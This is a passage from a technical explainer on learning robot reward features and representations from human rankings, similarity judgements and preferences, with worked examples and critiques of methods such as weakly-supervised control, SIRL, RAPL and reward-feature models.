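| $(0.9, -0.2)$, the original | $-0.73$ | $-0.20$ |
| $(0.5, 0)$, where the block ended up | $-0.17$ | $0$ |
| $(-1, 0.4)$, drawn at random | $-1.30$ | $-2.41$ |

Two pushes thus produce one example of success, one near miss and one example of pushing the wrong way, without more answers from people. In the experiments, the agent replaced 20 percent of goals with a later state from the same episode and another 20 to 50 percent with randomly drawn goals.

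The policy receives its observations through a different encoder, a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns without labels to compress and reconstruct images. The answers therefore determine what the agent practises but do not limit what it can observe. After training, the user supplies an image of the desired outcome, and the first encoder turns it into a goal.

### Where the distances come from

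The labels give only the order of the images. The distances between them come from the standard normal distribution of the generator's inputs. If training succeeds completely, a factor's median value has coordinate 0, and a value larger than 84 percent of the others has coordinate 1.

For a door whose angle varies evenly from 0 to 90 degrees, this stretches the scale at both ends. Opening the door from 45 to 60 degrees moves the coordinate by 0.43, while opening it from 72 to 87 degrees moves it by 0.99. Uniform sampling then favours extreme goals. If the coordinates run from $-3$ to 3, two thirds of the randomly drawn goals lie within about 14 degrees of fully shut or fully open. Taking goals from the agent's own experience would partly offset this bias.

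The order is still correct, so a robot that reaches its goal exactly has done the right thing. The distortion affects how much reward it gets for coming close and which goals it practises most.

### Results on simulated tasks

The researchers used a simulated Sawyer robot arm in twelve versions of three tasks: pushing a block, picking one up and opening a door. Harder versions added distractor blocks, lighting that changed at the start of each episode, or random colours. Each version had a dataset of 256 or 512 images, and the labels came from the simulator's factor values.

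The three baselines also practise reaching goals but use no labels. Hindsight experience replay (HER) introduced the trick of replacing goals after the fact, and the researchers adapted it to images. RIG draws imagined goals from a VAE's space, and SkewFit does the same but favours rarely seen states. Each method measures distance in its VAE's space, and the researchers pre-trained the VAEs on the same images that weakly-supervised control used.

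Weakly-supervised control learned faster than all three, and its lead was largest in the more complex scenes. The VAE fell further behind in those scenes because its coordinates tracked the position of the relevant block less closely. With one block on the table, the best coordinate had a correlation of 0.78 with the block's horizontal position. With three blocks, the best correlation for the blue block was 0.12, compared with 0.96 for the encoder trained on labels. A goal drawn from the VAE's space might therefore differ from the current scene mainly in the position of a distractor block, and practising such goals does little to help the agent move the blue one.

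To test whether the advantage comes from the labels or from how the method uses them, the researchers gave SkewFit the exact factor values and trained its VAE to predict them as well. This variant did worse than weakly-supervised control despite having more information. It still drew its goals from the whole VAE space, though, so the result mostly shows that adding a prediction task is a poor way to use labels. The comparison lacks a stronger baseline that would have used a simple ranking score for each factor as the goal space.

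Another test separated the choice of goals from the measurement of distance. The researchers let SkewFit draw goals in its own space but rewarded it by distance in the disentangled space. This helped slightly in harder scenes, such as pushing with three blocks, but SkewFit still performed well below the full method, so better distances alone are not enough. The researchers conclude that both parts are crucial. However, they did not test disentangled goals with VAE distances, so the experiment does not show how much the better distances add once the goals are good.

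The trained policies also roughly reached the goal values they were given. With three blocks, the correlation between the requested and final positions of the blue block was 0.78 horizontally and 0.89 vertically. For SkewFit it was 0.44 and 0.38, but these two figures are unreliable because the results varied so much between runs.

### How many answers, and how accurate

The pushing task with three blocks and changing light shows most clearly how many labels are required. The table shows the correlation between each factor's true value and its coordinate.

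| Labelled pairs | Gripper, horizontal | Blue block, horizontal | Blue block, vertical | Lowest of all nine factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 512 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

A coordinate whose correlation with a block's position is 0.8 gives only a rough estimate of that position. If the position varies evenly over 20 centimetres, a straight-line estimate has a typical error of about 3.5 centimetres, compared with about 1.4 centimetres at a correlation of 0.97. Policies seem to work despite some imprecision, since 1,024 pairs were generally enough for good performance on all the tasks where the researchers varied the number of pairs. On the door task with changing light, 128 pairs were enough to beat SkewFit.

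Each pair has a label for every factor, so 1,024 pairs with nine factors require 9,216 answers. That is about ten times the 900 comparisons used to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Collecting that many answers is reasonable if they serve many goals, but it would be hard to justify for a single goal. Asking only about the blue block would reduce the number to 2,048. The method still outperformed SkewFit without the labels for irrelevant factors such as the gripper and the lighting.

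Some factors are also harder to learn than others. In the pickup task with random lights and colours, 1,024 pairs gave a correlation of only 0.69 for the object's height. One likely reason is that the object lay on the table in 80 percent of the images. In 64 percent of random pairs, it would be on the table in both images, so comparing its height would not be informative.

People also make mistakes, which the researchers imitated by flipping labels at random. In the pushing tasks with changing light, correlations were around 0.8 with 5 percent of the labels flipped and around 0.6 to 0.7 with 10 percent flipped. The imitation is imperfect because people mostly confuse images that are nearly alike, while a random flip can also reverse an obvious case. The researchers measured only the encoder in this test, so the effect on a trained policy is unknown.

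They also tried 1,285 real images of five coloured blocks and a Franka robot arm. The arm often hid the blocks, so two cameras recorded each scene. The lighting varied and was not labelled. A person compared the positions of the blocks, and an encoder trained on the answers reached correlations from about 0.52 to 0.75 on test images. This shows that human answers about real scenes contain usable information, but the correlations are about as low as those from simulated labels with 10 percent errors. The researchers report no policy trained with this encoder.

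### What the theory guarantees

Shu and colleagues split disentanglement into two properties. Take a generator with a door number $z_1$ and a light number $z_2$. The door number is *consistent* if fixing it also fixes the angle of the door in the image, whatever the light number is. It is *restricted* if changing it changes the angle and nothing else. These can come apart. Suppose

$$\text{angle} = z_1, \qquad \text{brightness} = z_1 + z_2$$

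Fixing $z_1$ fixes the angle, so the door number is consistent. But raising $z_1$ also brightens the room, so it is not restricted.

An encoder's door coordinate is consistent if it stays the same whenever the door's angle does, even when the light changes. A reward for opening the door requires this consistency so that a robot gets the same reward for the same angle in strong or dim light.

Shu and colleagues prove that rankings on a factor guarantee consistency for that factor, provided that the generator's labelled pairs have the same distribution as the real ones. Rankings on one factor do not guarantee that its number is restricted. But if every factor has its own rankings, every number is consistent, and restriction follows because changing only the door number leaves the other numbers, and therefore the other factors, unchanged. Full disentanglement therefore requires answers about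 everything that varies, except background variation that the user is willing to treat as noise. A reward for one factor can be built from answers about that factor alone.

The researchers tested the theory on five standard image datasets. Among 864 models trained on one of them, consistency and restriction were strongly correlated, even though neither implies the other and each model was trained for only one property of one factor. They attribute the correlation to the networks themselves but do not explain it. An encoder may therefore be better disentangled than its labels can guarantee, but this can't be relied on.

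Robot data break several of the assumptions behind the proofs:

- **Every factor must be recoverable from the image.** A block behind the robot's arm is not.
- **Continuous factors must vary smoothly.** In the pickup tasks, the object has a height of exactly zero in most images. In the others it sits in the gripper, so the two positions move together.
- **Possible scenes must connect.** The rules for combining guarantees about different factors need a route between any two scenes that changes only some of the factors at each step and passes only through possible scenes. If a dataset contains only open doors by day and shut doors by night, there is no such route from one group to the other.
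- **The generator must match the data exactly.** One of the datasets that Shu and colleagues used contains 737,280 images, with every combination of factors. The simulated robot datasets have 512 at most, and the real Franka dataset has 1,285.

Correlated factors also conflict with the bell curves. The theory allows correlated factors if the generator's inputs can be correlated too, but weakly-supervised control draws each input independently. If such a generator matched the images and all the labels perfectly, the real factors would have to be independent as well. The positions of a gripper and the object it holds are correlated, so no perfect match exists and the guarantee cannot strictly apply. The theorem therefore does not predict the good correlations in simulation, but they are evidence that the method tolerates violations of the theorem's assumptions.

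Even a valid guarantee covers only the situations in the data. Suppose someone photographed a door at sunrise, so that the room became brighter as the door opened. A coordinate that measures brightness would order every pair correctly and count as consistent, but it would fail when the door was open at night.

Users can check for this problem without measuring any angles by using pairs of images that show the door at the same angle under different lighting. If the average squared difference in the door coordinate is 0.02 for these pairs and 0.5 for random pairs, the consistency score that Shu and colleagues define is $1 - 0.02/0.5 = 0.96$. A coordinate that measured brightness would score close to zero.

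### Choosing factors in advance

The weakly-supervised control paper acknowledges that someone must say which factors matter and that this may take expertise, but expects it to take much less than writing a reward or giving demonstrations. That seems right for a factor like the position of a block, but less so for what makes a robot's movement look hesitant.

If the list omits a factor, the researchers expect the agent to need longer on some tasks. More seriously, a robot that knocks over a glass while moving the block loses no reward if nobody listed the glass's position.

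The researchers worry more about adding spurious factors, because the agent may be "blinded" to parts of the world. If the user marks lighting as relevant, for example, many goals will include a brightness that the robot cannot produce. With a lighting goal of 1 and a room at $-1$, the agent loses 4 points at every step whatever it does. Moving a block by half a unit to its exact goal gains only 0.25 per step, so the useful signal is small compared with a penalty that varies from episode to episode.

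The encoder also stops training before the agent starts exploring. An agent that learns to tip a block on its edge may produce images unlike anything in the dataset, and its reward then depends on the values the encoder happens to assign them. The frozen reward model in the Pong experiment failed for a similar reason. The researchers suggest collecting more labels while the agent learns, but note that the new images would be less balanced than those in a dataset prepared in advance.

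### Later methods

Later work filled some of these gaps, including the lack of a policy on a real robot. In *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Representation for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Qian, You and colleagues (2022) trained a robot to push cups using a different kind of label, which marks only that two images share a factor, such as the colour of the cup. If two cups have the same colour, swapping the colour parts of their codes should leave both reconstructed images unchanged, and training penalises any difference.

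Their encoder represents position with two numbers, which set how far a picture of the cup is shifted across a fixed background. Equal changes in these numbers shift the picture by equal amounts, so distances have a physical meaning that rankings alone could not give them. In simulation, the agent succeeded 85 percent of the time with familiar cups and 84 percent with new ones, compared with 89 percent for an agent that received the true coordinates. The rate with familiar cups fell to 75 percent without randomly drawn replacement goals, and to 19 percent when the researchers also removed the sliding mechanism.

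Qian and colleagues then fitted the encoder to 90 real images and moved the policy to a real UR5 arm without retraining it. The policy succeeded in 73 percent of 30 trials with familiar cups and 70 percent of 30 trials with new ones, a difference of one trial. The scenes contained only one cup, and the researchers consider separating several objects an unsolved problem.

Still images also cannot show how softly a robot walks. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) point out that weakly-supervised control handles only static visual properties, and they use comparisons of short clips instead. They drop the adversarial generator and fit a score for each attribute with the Bradley-Terry formula.

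A task is then a list of target scores. To train a reward for all such lists, the method generates comparisons without asking people, and the clip closer to the target wins each one. With a target of 2 for step size and $-1$ for softness, a clip that scores $(1.5, -1)$ is 0.5 away and beats a clip that scores $(0, 0)$, which is about 2.2 away.

A user watches the result and asks for more or less of an attribute, and the method finds the target by repeatedly halving the range. On four simulated tasks with 20 target behaviours each, this version succeeded for 80 to 100 percent of the targets, after an average of 2.5 to 6.4 pieces of feedback. Ordinary preference learning also succeeded every time on two of the tasks, but it took 85 and 162 answers on average, and on a task with a simulated snake it succeeded for only 5 percent of the targets.

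These figures leave out the work of learning the attributes, which took about 200 clips ranked on each of two attributes. A person who ranked 200 clips by inserting them one at a time into a list would need up to 1,345 comparisons per attribute. If both attributes took that many, learning them would start to save effort on the lane-changing task after about 17 targets, since ordinary preference learning took 162 answers per target. A company that sells the same robot to thousands of people would pass that point quickly, but someone who trains a single robot might not.

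The method failed most often near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one case, raising the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62 did not produce a longer step, and the search got stuck. The attribute scores remained accurate there, so Guan and colleagues attribute the failures to the reward network, which has to learn a different ordering of the clips for every possible target.

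Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) remove this reward network in *AlignDiff*. They object that it judges single steps, although an attribute such as humanness belongs to a whole movement, and that the agent needs further training for each new preference. They had crowd workers compare clips on each attribute separately and used the answers to train a network that scores entire trajectories. The scores served as labels for training a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible trajectory through many small changes. Given target strengths for the attributes, the diffusion model generates several plans. The scoring network selects the plan closest to the targets, the robot carries out the first step of that plan, and the process repeats.

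The user also specifies which attributes currently matter. This has to be separate from the target strengths, because a target of 0 for speed means the slowest possible movement, while leaving speed out allows any speed. In weakly-supervised control, adding a factor to the goals would require training the policy again. With AlignDiff, the user can change the selection while the robot is moving, but only among the attributes on the original list. Dong and colleagues report that their method matched requested strengths better than the baselines on simulated movement tasks. They also found human labels useful even for attributes that a program could measure, such as speed, because the resulting behaviours were more distinct.

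## Building a space from judgements of similarity

Ranking on named factors requires someone to name the factors first. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, imagine a robot that brings its owner a mug of coffee. The owner sometimes wants it to carry a favourite mug low, so that the mug would survive a fall, and at other times wants it to stay well above the table, because steam from a hot meal confuses its camera. A full mug should stay away from the laptop, while a small espresso can go beside it to leave the rest of the table free. The desired behaviour changes, but it depends on the same features, height and distance from the laptop. An owner who couldn't list these features could still watch three clips of the robot and say which two are most alike.

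### The triplet loss

Suppose a person judges that clip $a$ is more like clip $b$ than clip $c$. An encoder $\phi$ should then place $a$ closer to $b$ than to $c$. The *triplet loss* measures how far it falls short:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \lVert\phi(a)-\phi(b)\rVert^2 - \lVert\phi(a)-\phi(c)\rVert^2 + \alpha\big)$$

The margin $\alpha$ is the amount by which the second squared distance must exceed the first before the loss reaches zero.

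An encoder with a single output might place $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 0, 2 and $-1$, which contradicts the answer. With a margin of 1, the loss is $4 - 1 + 1 = 4$, and its slopes with respect to the three positions are $-6$, 4 and 2. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 moves the clips to 0.3, 1.8 and $-1.1$, and the loss falls to $2.25 - 1.96 + 1 = 1.29$. A second step brings the loss to zero, after which this answer has no effect. In practice the algorithm adjusts the encoder's weights rather than the positions, so each answer also moves clips that nobody compared.

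The margin prevents the encoder from reaching zero loss by putting every clip at the same point. With a margin of 1, that trivial solution has a loss of 1 on every answer.

### Why the axes have no names

The loss depends only on the distances between clips. Suppose three clips lie at $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where the first coordinate is the mug's height and the second its distance from the laptop. Rotating the space by 45 degrees moves them to $(0,0)$, $(1.41, 1.41)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The distances stay the same, so the rotated space fits the answers just as well, but raising the mug now changes both coordinates. Reflecting the space or shifting all the points by the same amount also preserves the distances.

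Rotation does no harm if the reward is a weighted sum of coordinates. The weights $(1, 0)$, which reward only height on the original map, become $(0.71, 0.71)$ on the rotated map and give the three clips the same rewards of 0, 2 and 0. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes a method that searches a learned space of robot behaviours using such weighted sums and infers each user's weights from rankings.

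Overall scale is usually arbitrary too, because doubling all the distances leaves their order unchanged. The margin sets only a minimum scale, since enlarging a map that already fits all the answers never increases the loss.

*Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) proves that scale can be recovered if the formula for people's mistakes is known. Under a Bradley-Terry formula for squared distances, if people say 73 percent of the time that $a$ is closer to $b$ than to $c$, the squared distance from $a$ to $c$ is 1 greater than the squared distance from $a$ to $b$. These differences leave one constant unknown, because the same amount could be added to every squared distance. But the points must also fit into $d$ dimensions, and with more than $d+2$ items only one value of the constant allows that. For example, suppose four clips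 lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Adding 1 to their squared distances would change the distance between neighbours to 1.41 and the distance between clips two places apart to 2.24. The clips could not then lie on a line, because two steps of 1.41 make 2.83.

Even this result does not determine the space's rotation, reflection or shift. It also requires the right formula for people's judgements, including how careless they are, and nobody knows that formula for a real user.

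### How many answers are enough

The general problem of placing items on a map from comparisons of their distances is called *ordinal embedding*. For $n$ items in $d$ dimensions, Jain and colleagues show that a number of answers on the order of $d\,n\log n$ is enough to predict further answers well. With $|S|$ answers, the expected loss on a random triplet exceeds that of the true map by at most

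$$8L\gamma\sqrt{\frac{18\,d\,n\log n}{|S|}}$$

plus a term that depends on neither $n$ nor $d$. Here $L$ limits how steeply the loss can change, and $\gamma$ is the largest squared distance of an item from the centre of the map. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no method could manage with a slower rate of growth.

The result assumes that the algorithm draws its triplets independently and uniformly from all possible ones, that errors are independent, and that the items fit within a bounded region of $d$ dimensions. Recovering the distances also requires a known formula for the errors, although prediction does not. Real answers may well violate the assumption that errors are independent. For example, if the camera angle hides how near the mug is to the laptop, people will repeatedly make the same mistake.

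For 100 clips in two dimensions, $d\,n\log n$ is about 920, and for 200 clips it is about 2,120. These figures show how the number of answers grows, but they shouldn't be used to decide how many to collect. If $L$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, getting the bound below 0.1 would take over 100 million answers, although 100 clips allow only 485,100 different triplets.

The number of comparisons needed to sort clips on named factors grows at the same rate. Inserting 100 clips into a ranked list on each of two factors takes at most 1,146 comparisons. Not knowing the factors' names therefore need not make the number of answers grow faster, and the main drawback is that the axes come out unlabelled. The theorem also lets each item's position be chosen independently, whereas a robot's encoder must place clips that nobody has judged. The number of answers needed for that depends on the network and the variety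 of the clips, and only experiments can determine it.

### Learning features before any task is set

In SIRL, short for similarity-based implicit representation learning, people pick the two most similar clips out of three. Neither chosen clip is designated as the reference, so Bobu and colleagues compute the triplet loss with each as the reference in turn and add the results. They then freeze the encoder. For each new task or user, they fit a small reward network on top of it, using ordinary preferences and the Bradley-Terry formula.

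The first tests of SIRL used a scripted teacher, on a small grid and on a simulated Jaco arm. Each clip of the arm consisted of 2,037 numbers, and four features mattered: the arm's height above the table, the tilt of its hand, and its distances from a laptop and a person. The teacher picked the two clips whose features were closest.

Bobu and colleagues trained other encoders on the same number of preference answers, which came from one simulated person or from 10 or 50 with different rewards. A VAE learned from the clips alone, and another encoder kept its random starting weights. They tested how well a linear formula could recover the true features from each encoder's output, and how well rewards built on the encoder predicted preferences for 20 new reward functions.

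With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL did best on both measures in both environments. With 100 answers on the arm, it predicted preferences no better than the random encoder. Surprisingly, the random encoder often beat encoders trained on preferences. An encoder trained on preferences for one task may learn to rely on details that happen to accompany good behaviour in that task. Dividing the answers among more people doesn't necessarily solve this, since 1,000 answers from 50 people leave only 20 for each person's reward.

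In a user study, ten people, most with technical backgrounds, each answered 100 similarity questions about the arm. Only its height and its distance from the laptop mattered this time. The pooled answers trained one encoder. Each person then received a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that meant the robot should stay high above the table, and answered 100 preference questions.

The encoder recovered the two features about twice as well as a random one, and rewards built on it predicted the users' preferences better ($p = 0.025$). The result was nearly the same for a tenth person's preferences when the encoder trained on the other nine people's similarity answers ($p = 0.043$). This comparison is the most useful for judging reuse, because the tenth person contributed nothing to the encoder. However, the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some users found that the similarity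 of clips depended on the viewpoint. The study also compared SIRL only with the random encoder.

Hundreds of answers are a lot to ask of one household, but Bobu and colleagues suggest collecting them from many people. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) instead uses what users do while exploring a robot's behaviours as training data.

### Deciding which kinds of variety to search for

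Judgements of similarity can also guide a search for many different behaviours. *Quality-diversity* algorithms take a space that describes how solutions differ, divide it into cells, and keep the best solution they find for each cell. For a robot arm, each cell might be a region its tip can reach, so the search would produce a good posture for each region. A designer normally defines this space by hand.

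Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the space from judgements of which of two solutions is more similar to a third. A triplet loss trains a linear map from a solution's features to two numbers, which define a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Early solutions are mostly poor and don't show what later ones will look like, so the method collects a quarter of the judgements at each of four points during the search and updates the map each time.

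The table gives the total quality of the solutions across all cells, on a scale the researchers define by the true positions of the arm's tip or of a robot in a maze. AURORA is a family of methods that learn the space by compressing data, without any similarity judgements. Its figure in each row is for the variant that did best in that row.

| Task and solutions counted | AURORA | Answers all at the start | Answers in four rounds | True positions |
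|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, everything found | 53.0 | 54.5 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Arm, final archive | 18.3 | 31.8 | 56.4 | 74.8 |
| Maze, everything found | 40.0 | 35.6 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Maze, final archive | 22.9 | 23.7 | 22.5 | 42.7 |

Asking in rounds clearly helped with the arm. In the maze, the search found nearly as much as it did with the true positions but kept little more than half of it, no better than the alternatives. Ding and colleagues report that the method learned a rotated version of the maze, which may be the reason. Rotation does not harm a weighted sum, but it can leave part of a grid unusable. A square turned by 45 degrees fills only half of the upright square that just encloses it, so up to half of the grid's cells could never hold a solution.

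A program, rather than people, answered the questions in both tests, using the true positions. It gave 1,000 answers for the arm and 200 for the maze. The tests therefore show that the method can recover a known space from consistent answers, but not that people judge similarity this way. With 20 percent of the arm answers reversed, the method still did better than asking all the questions at the start and getting answers with no errors. Ding and colleagues also found that the quality of the search closely tracked how well the map predicted answers held back for checking, so users can use those predictions to judge whether they have collected enough answers.

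A third task, generating varied images from a text prompt, used human judgements. People labelled 20,000 triplets of images, and a model trained on those labels produced 10,000 similarity judgements. Viewers found the resulting sets of images more varied than ordinary sets in 67 percent of comparisons and less varied in 25 percent.

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023), a concurrent work, uses judgements of both the most similar and the most different pair among three items, and reports better results than Ding and colleagues' method. *AutoQD* (2025) searches for diverse behaviours without human judgements, though its evaluation still relies on expert-defined spaces.

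### Turning preferences into similarity

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, also train on triplets, but they ask people to rank three videos by preference rather than judge their similarity. If someone ranks video $i$ first, $j$ second and $k$ third, the method treats $j$ as more similar to $i$ than $k$ is.

The second-best return is always closer to the best than the third-best is, but the second-best video may not look more like the best one. Suppose the best video shows a robot picking up a fork by the handle and placing it gently in a bowl. In the second, the robot holds the fork by the tines but still places it gently. In the third, it holds the handle but drops the fork from a height. The third video looks more like the first for most of its length, yet the encoder learns to place the second closer to the first. The answers therefore describe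 what one person wants in one task, whereas SIRL tries to exclude such preferences.

The method, representation-aligned preference-based learning (RAPL), uses the rankings to fine-tune a vision encoder already trained on a large collection of images. It compares videos by *optimal transport*, which matches the frames of one video to those of another so that the total weighted difference between matched frames is as small as possible. Suppose an encoder with one output places a robot's two frames at 0 and 3 and an expert's two frames at 1 and 3. If the difference is the distance between matched frames and each frame has a weight of one half, the best matching pairs 0 with 1 and 3 with 3, for a total of 0.5. Pairing 0 with 3 and 3 with 1 gives 2.5.

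A Bradley-Terry formula turns these costs into probabilities for training the encoder. The definition printed in the paper has an extra minus sign that would make the most different videos count as the most alike, so a correct implementation needs the opposite sign. After training, the reward for each of the robot's frames is the negative of that frame's share of the cost, here $-0.5$ and 0. The robot is therefore rewarded at every step for resembling a video that the person likes.

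This matching ignores the order of the frames. If the encoder processes each frame separately, a video of a door opening has a distance of zero from the same video played backwards, so the reward doesn't distinguish opening from closing.

In simulation, a Franka arm had to push two blocks to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings from a scripted teacher, the arm trained with RAPL succeeded in about 70 percent of attempts, close to the result with the true reward. The other methods, including an ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings, rarely got past 10 percent. With 25 rankings, RAPL still reached about 45 percent. RAPL also had ten expert videos to match, which the ordinary reward model did not use. However, other encoders failed with the same matching reward, so the videos alone don't explain the difference. An encoder trained on videos of the Franka arm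 also worked for a different arm, a Kuka, on the same task without new rankings.

The claim that RAPL needs five times less real preference data comes from tests on a physical robot. Tian and colleagues collected 20 rankings for each of three tasks and used RAPL to generate 200 more. They then fine-tuned the robot's policy on the generated rankings with direct preference optimisation. For comparison, they did the same with 100 rankings labelled by hand. The table shows the share of 15 trials in which the robot behaved as the user wanted.

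| Task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary reward model, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward model, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 hand-labelled rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Place a fork gently | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Lift a bag of chips by its edge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

RAPL matched the hand labels on two tasks and fell behind on the fork. With 15 trials, a difference of 0.1 amounts to one or two attempts. The factor of five compares 100 hand labels with RAPL's 20 rankings, but the researchers didn't try fewer hand labels, and 50 might have worked as well as 100. RAPL's advantage over an ordinary reward model with the same 20 rankings is better supported, because it is large on all three tasks. Needing fewer labels would matter in practice, since collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. *Video-Based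 Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies optimal transport to agents that learn from fixed recordings.

### Does similarity depend on the task?

Bobu and colleagues describe similarity questions as independent of the task, but they doubt that this is entirely true. Some of their users struggled to weigh one feature against the other. Suppose clip $a$ shows the mug 10 centimetres above the table and 50 centimetres from the laptop. In clip $b$ the mug is at the same height but 10 centimetres from the laptop, and in clip $c$ it is at the same distance from the laptop but 40 centimetres above the table. Someone who counts every centimetre equally finds $c$ more like $a$, because $c$ differs from $a$ by 30 centimetres and $b$ differs by 40. Someone worried about breaking the mug might count height twice, which raises the difference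 for $c$ to 60 and makes $b$ more like $a$.

Similarity answers depend on how much each feature matters to the person. They are still more reusable than preferences because they don't record whether more or less of a feature is better. For example, an owner who wants the mug near the laptop may give the same answers as one who wants it far away.

An encoder can still be useful if the weights are somewhat biased. If people's answers lead it to represent height at a tenth of its proper scale, a later reward can multiply height by ten, although this also multiplies the encoder's errors. If nobody considered height when answering, the encoder may drop it, and no reward built on the frozen encoder can recover it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) proposes changing a robot's representation through language, which might repair such gaps.

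The success with the tenth user is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the researchers had explained both features and given examples of possible preferences before anyone answered a similarity question. They acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" what people paid attention to. Everyone had the same two features in mind, and the later tasks required no others.

Judgements of quality may also affect judgements of similarity. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people rated sets of five stories for quality and variety. One method's stories scored only 1.8 out of 5 for quality. Relative to the other methods, it did worse on human ratings of variety than on an automatic measure, possibly because people give less credit for variety among bad stories. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern,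 but with a language model as the judge. If the same happens with robots, people might group two clumsy movements together because both are bad, even when they fail in different ways.

Researchers could directly test whether the space depends on the task by showing people the same triplets with different purposes, such as protecting the mug or protecting the laptop, and repeating some triplets without changing the purpose. If, for example, 15 percent of answers changed on repetition and 40 percent changed with the purpose, the space would clearly depend on the task. None of the experiments with SIRL, quality diversity or RAPL included this check. Without it, it is safer to collect answers from people who use the robot for different things, because one person may notice a feature that another overlooks.

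## Sharing comparisons across tasks and people

Answers about similarity don't show what people want, so each task still needs its own preference data afterwards. Preferences can also train a reusable encoder if they come from many tasks or many people. The data must record which task or person each answer came from, so that conflicting answers aren't pooled.

### One encoder, many sets of weights

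The simplest model gives task or person $i$ the reward

$$r_i(\sigma) = w_i \cdot \phi(\sigma)$$

for a segment $\sigma$. The encoder $\phi$ turns the segment into $d$ numbers and is the same for everyone, while the $d$ weights in $w_i$ belong to one task or person. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_i \cdot (\phi(A) - \phi(B))}}$$

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call this a reward-feature model. It is a space of weights on features, but nobody has to list the features because training fits $\phi$ and all the weights together to everyone's answers. Earlier preference methods for simulated driving learned only the weights, on hand-coded features such as collision avoidance and speed. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) was an early attempt to learn the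 features from comparisons too.

To add a person, the algorithm freezes $\phi$ and fits a new $w$. Each answer reduces to a difference $\phi(A) - \phi(B)$, so the fit is an ordinary logistic regression. Suppose the encoder's two outputs measure the speed and noise of a door opening, and a new owner's weights start at $(0, 0)$. In the first comparison, clip $A$ is faster by 2 and quieter by 1, a difference of $(2, -1)$, and the owner prefers it. One gradient step of size 0.5 moves the weights to $(0.5, -0.25)$ and raises the probability of that answer from 0.5 to 0.78. In the second comparison, $A$ is faster by 1 but noisier by 3, and the owner prefers $B$. The next step moves the weights to $(0.28, -0.91)$, which describes someone who likes speed a little and dislikes noise a lot. The model now gives the owner's two answers probabilities of 0.81 and 0.92.

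The loss is convex in $w$, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. But if some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss further. With few answers, the algorithm therefore needs a penalty on large weights or early stopping.

Only the encoder carries over to the next task. Each task still has a scalar reward, $w_i \cdot \phi$, and maximising it means training another policy, unless the agent already has policies for many weight vectors, for example through successor features.

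### What the answers leave undetermined

Take any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $M$, replace $\phi$ by $M\phi$, and replace every $w_i$ by $M^{-\top} w_i$. The rewards stay the same:

$$(M^{-\top} w_i) \cdot (M\phi) = w_i^\top M^{-1} M \phi = w_i \cdot \phi$$

For example, suppose the encoder outputs twice the speed as its first number and the sum of speed and noise as its second. Weights of $(1, -2)$ on speed and noise then become $(1.5, -2)$ on the encoder's outputs. A clip with speed 3 and noise 1 has a reward of $3 - 2 = 1$ using speed and noise, and $9 - 8 = 1$ using the encoder's outputs. Preferences therefore allow the space to be stretched and skewed, in addition to the rotation that similarity answers allowed.

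If the data are varied enough, the only other change that preserves all the predictions is adding a constant vector to every $\phi(\sigma)$. This is because the predictions determine how much each person gains from $A$ over $B$, and the gains of $d$ people with linearly independent weight vectors determine $\phi(A) - \phi(B)$. So if two encoders make identical predictions, the differences between clips under one encoder are a linear function of the differences under the other. That function is invertible if the clips also vary in all $d$ dimensions.

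The condition about people matters for reuse. If every contributor dislikes noise exactly half as much as they like speed, the single feature "speed minus half the noise" fits all their answers. These answers don't require the encoder to represent the two properties separately, and no weight on that single feature can describe the preferences of a later owner who likes speed but doesn't mind noise.

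Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each output of the encoder as a criterion that people use. That reading isn't justified without a further constraint, because a mixture of criteria fits the answers equally well. Comparing people by their weights is also unreliable. An owner who cares only about speed has weights $(1, 0)$, and one who cares only about noise has weights $(0, 1)$. These are at right angles, but after the change above they become $(0.5, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$, which seem to conflict. It is safer to compare people by the preferences the model predicts for them.

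### Fitting the weights directly

Barreto and colleagues tested the model on language, where a rater compares two answers to a prompt. They used 60,829 training pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers, and replaced the last layer of a small language model with several outputs, one per feature. Each simulated rater liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as an answer's length or number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 different raters. The encoder had to learn useful features from these raters' choices alone.

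The researchers then fitted weights for 500 new raters. With ten answers from each, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70 percent of their other choices. Thirty answers worked well, and more helped only slightly. In a second comparison, the researchers used the weights from 30 answers to help choose among up to 40 responses from a language model. The new raters preferred these choices to those of a reward model shared by everyone.

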